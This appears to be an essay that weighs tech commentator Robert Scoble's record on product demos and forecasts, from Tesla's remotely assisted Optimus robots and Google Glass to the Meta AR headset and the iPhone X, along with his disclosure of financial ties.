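At a Tesla party near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's humanoid Optimus robots danced, chatted with guests and mixed drinks. Fortune (2025) later noted that Tesla did not advertise that people were controlling some of them remotely. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous*, Musk gave no sign when talking about the robots that they were less than fully autonomous. The demo made the robots look more capable than they were, and one X user concluded that the technology was "years ahead of any competition".

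At the party, Scoble asked one of the robots how much of it was AI. A voice replied that it couldn't disclose that, but when he pressed, it said "it might be some". Scoble then posted a video of a robot serving a drink, with the words "This is not wholly AI. A human is remote assisting."

TechSpot reported that Scoble had shared videos of the robots first and revealed the human help later. But the post reproduced in Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'* (2024) contains both the video and the disclosure, and is dated the day after the party, so any delay probably lasted only hours. News sites in the United States and India then reported what he had found. In this case Scoble made a demo more visible, but he also gave people a reason to doubt it.

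Asking about a demo falls well short of testing it. Scoble also posted that an engineer had told him AI was running Optimus when it walked, but he gave no evidence beyond the engineer's word. He reported the most important fact about the demo but stayed enthusiastic about the product. He called it "real impressive" that Tesla had brought so many robots into a crowd, and looked forward to seeing the following year how fast Optimus was learning.

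A robot video can mislead people even when nobody is operating the robot. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University and co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, made this point in TechNews' *人型機器人影片爆紅背後的迷思* (2026), a Taiwanese article on viral robot videos. He warned that such clips inflate people's ideas of what the machines can do, because they don't show that a robot can perform a task reliably and repeatedly in a real setting. Hurst has a commercial interest in how people judge rival robots, but the point doesn't depend on trusting him, because a clip of one success doesn't show how many failures came before it.

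Some of Tesla's competitors began adding "no teleoperation" to their videos. Gizmodo traces this to a January 2024 clip in which Optimus folded a shirt while the hand of the person guiding it kept appearing at the edge of the picture. The label is still the maker's own claim, but it is a specific claim about how the demo was done. Someone reposting a video could ask whether a person was guiding the robot.

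### Two pairs of glasses and a transparent phone

Scoble's older enthusiasms are useful as evidence because we know how the products turned out. In April 2013 he reviewed Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small screen in the corner of the wearer's view. ITV's *Google Glass review* (2013) quoted his conclusion that he would never live another day without it. ETCentric's *Scoble Praises Google Glass* (2013) quoted him more fully, including the qualification "(or a competitor)".

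Scoble had hardly taken Google Glass off for two weeks except to sleep. He had given five speeches in it, worn it through airports four times and let hundreds of people try it. He thought its success would depend on the price, and that at $200 it would be a "major hit".

By the end of the year he was calling Glass "doomed" for 2014. MacDailyNews quoted him as saying he had heard the price wouldn't fall below $500 that year. He also wrote that "even I don't want to wear them around". He now expected the market to arrive in 2016, and PhoneArena's *Scoble* reported that he didn't think Glass would be a "big deal" until 2020. He was right about 2014 but wrong about 2016, because Google had discontinued the consumer version in 2015. Google kept a business version until March 2023 (Korn, 2023, *Google to stop selling Google Glass smart glasses, shifting focus to AR*).

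Glass doesn't fit the criticism well, because Scoble had used it for most of his waking hours before he praised it. He misjudged whether other people would want it and whether he would still want it himself by the winter, which two weeks of use by an enthusiast can't settle. In early 2016 he told Kent Bye, in *Robert Scoble’s Mind was Blown by the Meta AR Glasses*, that Glass had been "a shitty product". He said the mirror flaked and the battery lasted 45 minutes when recording video. He had been furious when Google tried to sell it to ordinary people, because it wasn't finished.

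The interview with Bye was mainly about a different pair of glasses, made by Meta, an augmented reality startup unconnected to the company that now owns Facebook. Scoble had tried its new headset about a week earlier and called it "the most important demo I've ever had", out of thousands. He had placed virtual televisions around a room and touched a hologram of a human body, which split into muscles, blood vessels and bones. An earlier Meta demo had left him thinking that the technology was still a long way off.

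Scoble had much less evidence for his comparison with rival products. Friends who had seen all three told him that Magic Leap's glasses were the best, Meta's second and Microsoft's HoloLens "a distant third". He repeated this ranking even though he had not been able to see the HoloLens demo at the conference where he was speaking. He did say that the ranking came from friends, so listeners could discount it.

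"Three years and we're going to have it on our face," he told Bye. But he also said that Meta's headset was bulky, expensive, tethered and short of software, and that he would be just as furious if the company tried to sell it to consumers in that state. Anyone who heard the whole interview would have come away with a fairly sober view of the headset but far too hopeful a view of the market.

Just under three years later, Meta was insolvent. According to Engadget's *Mystery company buys Meta's augmented reality tech* (2019), an investment fell through after the Chinese government asked the lead investor to reconsider it. Meta put two-thirds of its 100 employees on unpaid leave in September 2018, and its lender later sold the assets. Engadget still considered the headset "pretty decent". The demo may have accurately shown what the glasses could do, and testing them more carefully in 2016 would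 not have revealed that Meta would run out of money.

The iPhone forecast didn't involve a demo. In October 2016 Scoble predicted on Facebook that the next iPhone would be built around augmented reality and look like a clear piece of glass. Apple announced the iPhone X the following September, and it matched neither prediction. "In almost all ways was I wrong," Scoble wrote that day. He blamed his sources and himself: "What my sources told me fit into my world view too tightly." He had also put too much weight on the founders of companies Apple had bought and on the passion of others in the field.

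In *Robert Scoble was wrong about iPhone X* (2017), Josh Bernoff, a former technology analyst, praised Scoble for making a clear prediction, admitting without excuses that it had failed, and explaining why so that others could learn from it. Bernoff disclosed that he had edited *The Fourth Transformation*, which he had thought at the time was a little too optimistic about dates.

Bernoff also argued that Scoble wasn't really wrong, "just early", and guessed that the phone Scoble had imagined might appear in 2018, but it didn't. The iPhone X was an ordinary opaque phone, and its face-unlocking sensor, which Bernoff thought reviewers were underrating, became standard on later models. The "just early" defence is too generous because Scoble had named a particular product. If early forecasts never counted as wrong, a prediction that some technology is coming could hardly ever fail.

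### Finding, testing and correcting

Scoble's supporters can reply that a curator's job is to find things and that other people can test them. This division of labour is reasonable, and it works well for major models. Thousands of people try a new OpenAI release on its first day, so a vague post about it does little harm. The division works much less well for a startup with two hundred customers, because Scoble's post may be the only outside comment a reader ever sees. In both cases, it would help if he briefly said whether he had used the product.

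They can also point out that he corrects himself in public, as he did on the day of Apple's announcement and, after about eight months, on Glass. But both products were famous, so everyone was going to learn how they fared. When an obscure startup's app doesn't work, no launch event prompts a correction. Scoble would have to go back and check, and he has thousands of companies on his lists. His corrections are good evidence that he is honest about his mistakes, but much weaker evidence that he catches most of them.

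The Matic robot vacuum is the best counterexample to the claim that Scoble doesn't test products. Its founder demonstrated it in Scoble's home for the podcast in 2024, and Scoble was still using one in July 2026. Two years is long enough to find out whether a machine wears out or its owner gets bored with it, and boredom was part of what went wrong with Glass. But this is the experience of one household that wanted the product to succeed, and Scoble could test only a tiny share of what he posts about for that long.

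### Being right about AI in general

Another defence is that optimists about AI have mostly been right. Even superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, have underestimated it. In a 2022 forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

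This is a serious problem for the argument's conclusion. If readers expected too little of AI overall, posts that raised their expectations may have moved them closer to the truth. Someone who believed Scoble's general message in 2025 probably judged AI more accurately than someone who dismissed it.

But those forecasts were about what the best AI systems would be able to do, while a demo is a claim about one product. Suppose 20 of every 100 startup demos lead to something that works as shown, and faster progress doubles the number to 40. An optimist would be right that things had improved a lot, but 60 of the 100 products would still disappoint their buyers, and buyers couldn't work out which ones from the general trend.

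Scoble's closeness to the people who build AI raises a similar problem. In July 2026 he cited the time he spends with model builders as a reason not to worry. Builders do know things that outsiders don't, and his correct tip about early access to GPT-4 shows that such contacts can be useful. But builders also have money and years of work at stake, and they disagree about the dangers, so it matters which of them he talks to. Scoble described this risk when he explained his iPhone mistake, saying he had spent his time with people who were passionate about augmented reality and who told him what he already believed.

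### Payment, investment and free products

Scoble has sometimes been open about who pays him and what he stands to gain. He told Bye at the start of their interview that he travelled the world for Rackspace, which had asked him to "go see the future". In his post about the iPhone X, he mentioned that he was working on an investment fund for augmented reality, which gave him a financial reason to hope the technology would arrive soon. He and other early users bought Glass for $1,500 plus tax, and he joked that Google had got them to pay to be its "PR agent".

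Any ties he has to the makers of AI products are less clear. Improve the News Foundation doesn't name the startups he has advised, and Scoble doesn't say in his episode notes whether he bought his Matic or received it free. There is no evidence that any company has paid him for a favourable post about AI, and a missing disclosure doesn't mean he had anything to disclose. He could remove the doubt by publicly listing the companies he advises or has invested in, and by saying in a post when a product was free.
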